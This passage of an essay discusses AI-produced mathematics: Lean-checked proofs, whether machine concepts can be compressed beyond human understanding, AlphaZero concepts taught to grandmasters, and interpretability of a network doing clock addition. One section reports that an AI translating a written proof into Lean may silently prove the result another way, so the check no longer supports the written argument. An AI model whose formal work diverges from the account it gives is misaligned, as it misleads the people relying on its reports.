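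Shortening the proof can make ideas easier to extract because there is less to read. Sernau also released his version under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, while the original has no licence. But the short editions will be missing any interesting ideas in the arguments that Sernau and Claude replaced. Someone looking for ideas, and not just for the easiest way to the theorem, therefore has a reason to keep the original too.

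### When the words and the code differ

A guide to the proof can also be wrong even though the proof is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that fluid flow can break down, and it released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes an October paper on this result, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that when an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written argument is correct.

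For example, someone might claim that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the two 6s cancel. Lean will confirm the equality by ordinary arithmetic, but the written reason is still wrong, since cancelling the 6s in 16/63 would give 1/3. Likewise, an AI system that can't make a written step work in Lean may prove the same conclusion another way, and Lean won't detect the mismatch.

Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version. Each new explanation brings the problem back. Claude wrote all of the readable edition's extensive documentation, and Lean ignores comments when it checks a file, so someone who learns the argument from those comments is relying on text that Lean has not checked.

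To deal with this, Rubinstein says which facts he takes from the Lean development and lists what he has not proved, while Naskręcki separately marks the implications that Lean has checked. A mathematician could go further by stating each of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses in Lean and having Claude, or anyone else, derive it from the certified proof. That would show that the hypotheses are true and that the guide's outline is coherent, but the mathematician would still have to work out why each one is true.

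## Could machines compress mathematics in ways people cannot follow?

Someone who learns more definitions can write shorter statements and proofs. People can learn only so many, so they accept statements that are longer than necessary. Machines can store far more, and they might use definitions that work well for them but that people could never follow. Whole numbers are enough to illustrate this tradeoff.

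### Three dictionaries for the same numbers

Suppose we write each number below one million as a sum. Each term can be 1 or any number in a dictionary we have learned in advance.

| Dictionary | Entries to learn | Longest sum | Average sum | Terms for 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 10 | 5 | 54 terms | 27 terms | 54 |
| Powers of 2 | 19 | 19 terms | about 10 terms | 12 |
| Squares | 998 | 4 terms | about 3 terms | 4 |

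Writing 999,999 as a sum of powers of 10 takes nine copies each of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, but it can also be written as a sum of four squares, 999² + 43² + 10² + 7².

The best dictionary depends on how much someone will use it. Suppose that learning an entry takes as much effort as reading 1,000 terms. Moving from powers of 10 to powers of 2 means learning 14 more entries, but it saves about 17 terms per number, so a reader recovers that effort after about 820 numbers. Moving from powers of 2 to squares means learning 979 more entries to save about 7 terms per number, so a reader recovers that effort only after about 140,000 numbers. A person who reads ten numbers a day would need 38 years to read that many, while a computer could do it in under a second.

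A sum with few terms can still be long to write. If we write each square as its root, four roots can take up to 12 digits, twice as many as the original number. Short sums can also be hard to find. With powers of 10 or 2, we can find the shortest sum by repeatedly taking the largest power that fits, but with squares this method turns 23 into 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 and misses the shorter 9 + 9 + 4 + 1. Short sums are hard to read as well, since few people can see at a glance that 700² + 700² is larger than 989². Similarly, the compact edition of the Riemann proof is shorter than the readable edition but harder to follow.

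Even so, a mind with a large memory might do well to write numbers as sums of four squares. Aksenov and colleagues preferred the powers of 10 because human memory is limited, but that limit would not apply to such a mind. It could also multiply without leaving its own notation, because a formula of Euler's turns the product of two sums of four squares into another sum of four squares.

### More definitions or fewer?

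One prediction is that machines will have stranger definitions than people do, and more of them than people can learn. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines already have different concepts. They argue that people will need new words for the machines' concepts, and that each word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

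Asvin G. predicts nearly the opposite, that a machine that computes quickly may need fewer concepts than people do. People have small working memories and can't reliably follow long chains of reasoning, so, on this view, they build concepts until the remaining search is short enough for a human mind. In the number example, someone who can add 54 terms instantly gains little from learning 998 squares.

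He points out that people already accept different amounts of computation in proofs. In 1997, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the four colour proof's list of arrangements from 1,482 to 633, but mathematicians remained dissatisfied with the proof. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes uses a general argument for large numbers and a computer check for those below about 10^27. A machine might leave many more cases to calculation.

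So far the evidence favours Asvin G. In Aryal's measurements, OpenAI's AI-written library reused repeated steps far less than Mathlib did, and the original Riemann proof was about fifty times longer than its readable edition. But Claude wrote the code for both versions of that proof, so the length of the first can't be a fixed feature of how machines do mathematics. It may only show what a system produces when its goal is to finish a proof and nobody has asked it to keep the proof short.

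Machines have more memory and speed than people. More memory makes it easier to store many definitions, while more speed makes it easier to do without them by repeating calculations. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether a machine needs more resources to store a definition and recognise when to use it, or to repeat the calculation.

### Why fast machines still need shortcuts

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that neither advantage frees machines from the need to compress. They write that even agents a billion times faster than people could not deal with proofs a googol (10^100) lines long. An agent that had checked a billion billion lines per second for as long as the universe has existed would have got through about 4 × 10^35 lines, less than one part in 10^64 of such a proof.

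Speed also helps little with finding proofs. If every step offers 100 choices, a ten-step proof is one of 10^20 possible paths. A machine that searches a billion times faster can look only four or five steps further. A lemma that replaces twenty steps with one helps far more.

So any agent, however fast, has to work where definitions and lemmas make proofs short, but not necessarily where people do. The same numbers can be written compactly as sums of powers of 10 or as sums of squares, and a reader who knew only one system would find sums in the other unfamiliar. An agent could also work where proofs compress to a billion lines, which is short for the agent but useless to a person. Barkeshli and colleagues allow that the scale convenient for an AI might differ from the human one by a factor of a million. They regard this as small compared with the explosive growth of possible mathematics.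 That is true for the agent, but a human reader would face a proof of ten million pages instead of ten.

They leave open whether there are "alien forms of mathematics yet to be developed" and offer a thought experiment. Suppose two groups of mathematicians could not talk to each other, but each could consult an oracle that knew every provable statement. Both groups would learn quickly, but nobody knows whether they would build similar bodies of mathematics or drift apart indefinitely. If they would drift apart, the compressible regions of mathematics are probably so varied that the human ones are not the only choice.

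Today's language models learned from human mathematics, so their agreement with people can't settle this question. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a better test. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the activity of the program's network, although it had never seen a human game or been rewarded for playing like a person. This suggests that some concepts are useful enough for people and machines to find them independently. But most of the study looked for concepts that people already had, so it shows little about how much else the network had learned.

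### Too many, too strange or never stated

Machine concepts could be out of people's reach for three reasons. The simplest is that there are too many of them. A dictionary of a million squares contains nothing difficult, but nobody would learn it.

A single definition could also lack a short explanation, as with the list of 633 arrangements in the newer four colour proof. Each arrangement is easy to draw, but no known short description explains why the list contains these 633 and not others. A machine could build a whole theory on definitions like this. Lean would accept them, and people could read every word without getting an idea they could use.

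Finally, a concept could be implicit, existing only in a network's weights as a tendency to choose some proof steps over others. No library would contain it, because the machine would never have stated it. People could still check the finished proof, since it would contain the steps the concept helped choose. But to extend the theory without the machine, they would need some version of the concept themselves.

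*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can put a learned concept into words. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the replies the word should produce. They did this separately for seven properties, such as flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence replies. Then they asked the model what each word meant and tried using its answer in place of the word.

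On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the examples. The model's own longer description closed 83%, and the best one-word synonym only 39%. So most of these concepts could be explained in a few sentences, but not many could be reduced to a familiar word. The description did much worse for a word that made the model say "like" more often, closing 32% of the gap.

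One of the synonyms had a meaning that two models shared but no English speaker would guess. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence reply. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

The experiment is an easy test of translation, because people chose the seven properties and could already describe them. The researchers also trained a word for something less familiar, answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable. The word worked, while showing the model examples in its prompt generally did not. The model could therefore use a concept that people can define only by referring to another model.

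### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's implicit concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, so each chess position has more or less of it. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for the simplest direction along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. This produced many candidate concepts, many of them familiar or specific to a single position.

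Fewer than 2 in 100 of these candidates passed two filters. The first tested whether a candidate could be taught to another program. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, was trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and then tested on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a candidate only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in grandmasters' games did, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

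The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name or an explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
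|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, players improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square that the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later, though the detour looks like a waste of time. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

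Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to expect odd moves from AlphaZero, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles to rule this out. The researchers doubt that this effect was large, because such players already look for unusual ideas.

Nobody could say exactly what the players had learned. The method produces no written description of the concepts it teaches, and the researchers admit it is not immediately clear what their two main example puzzles have in common. If the gains are real, people can learn a machine's concept from a few examples without a definition.

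Mathematicians could try something similar. A prover's weaker and stronger versions will sometimes disagree about the next step in a proof, and a mathematician could study those cases and then try new ones. But chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well. The rules never change, every position has a short list of legal moves, and AlphaZero's choice provides an answer to aim for. A player only has to choose a move, so an implicit concept is enough. A theory needs definitions that people can write down and prove theorems about, so someone would still have to turn the new instinct into a definition.

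### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have also extracted concepts by examining a network's internals. In the classic case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorised these quickly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it started getting nearly all the unseen sums right.

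The network had learned to turn numbers into rotations. One part of it treats each number n as a rotation by 14n/113 of a full turn. For 100, that is 1,400/113 turns, which leaves 44/113 after removing whole turns. For 50, it leaves 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is also the rotation for 37. The network stores each rotation as a sine and a cosine, and adds two rotations with the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry.

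The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's rotation and the combined one. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998 because its rotation, 65/113, is almost the same. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14. If all five scores count equally, the total is 5 for 37 and only about 1.4 for 45.

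Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. A formula built from the five rotation speeds explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network's performance fell to chance when they removed those five speeds but improved slightly when they removed all the others. So the researchers had made an implicit concept explicit and tested it.

The concept was not new, though. Mathematicians have used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different speeds, for about two centuries. People understood the network because they already had the right theory, and someone who didn't know about sines and cosines might have seen only tables of numbers. The case shows that people can completely follow a machine's method even when it would be an eccentric way for a person to add, but not that they could recognise a concept missing from their own mathematics.

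Researchers later found related methods in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation to other groups, such as groups of rearrangements, with matrices in place of rotations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same angle formulas in an image-generating network that did sums with pictures. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random numbers a network starts with determine the speed of each unit.

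But different networks don't always learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings could learn qualitatively different methods for this task. If networks can do even clock addition in several ways, a large mathematical theory could have many versions, and people who learned one network's concepts might have to start again with the next.

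Researchers now analyze much larger networks. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they had used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to extract features from networks with billions of parameters. The tool learns a large dictionary of features and describes the network's activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them, much as numbers can be written as sums of a few squares. The drawbacks are similar too, since someone still has to work out what each entry means, and running the tool again from a different random start can give different entries. Barez and colleagues conclude that understanding of the models has lagged behind what they can do, and that the gap could widen as models grow.

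A feature also needs testing outside the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that studying a model's mechanisms can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that only other evidence can confirm them. Mathematics is well suited to such testing because someone who turns a feature into a definition can try to prove theorems about it, and a proof holds whether or not they interpreted the network correctly.

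### Can people learn anything that is written down?

Perhaps people can learn any definition once someone has stated it, given enough time and examples. Some historical evidence supports this, since undergraduates now learn definitions that mathematicians took decades to find, such as that of a manifold. The Mathlib measurements are also encouraging, because entries don't get noticeably longer as they get deeper.

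Asvin G. adds that people become fluent mainly by seeing many examples, and a concept they use without thinking takes up little working memory. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can sometimes learn a concept from examples even when no definition is available.

Working memory still limits how many conditions people can handle in one definition. The definition of a group has three, which a student can keep in mind together. If a definition had fifty conditions that didn't fall into natural clusters, a student could check them one at a time but would struggle to see how they worked together. Practice helps only if the conditions form patterns that a person can learn to treat as one thing.

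The length of a human life also limits how much mathematics one person can follow. Learning Mathlib's 135,000 definitions at ten a day would take 37 years. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to read the original Riemann proof, compared with a little over three months for the code in the readable edition. A billion-line proof would take more than 900 years. Mathematicians can partly overcome this limit by dividing the work, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups.

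Depth is harder to share, because each layer may depend on the one below. If every layer took a week to master, 300 layers would take about six years, but 5,000 would take about 96 years. In practice, people skip layers. Students use real numbers for years before learning how to construct them from fractions, and many never learn it. They can do this because a few simple rules about real numbers are enough for most purposes. A machine's definitions would let people skip layers only if the definitions came with similar rules. A machine that can always expand a definition in full needs such rules less than people do.
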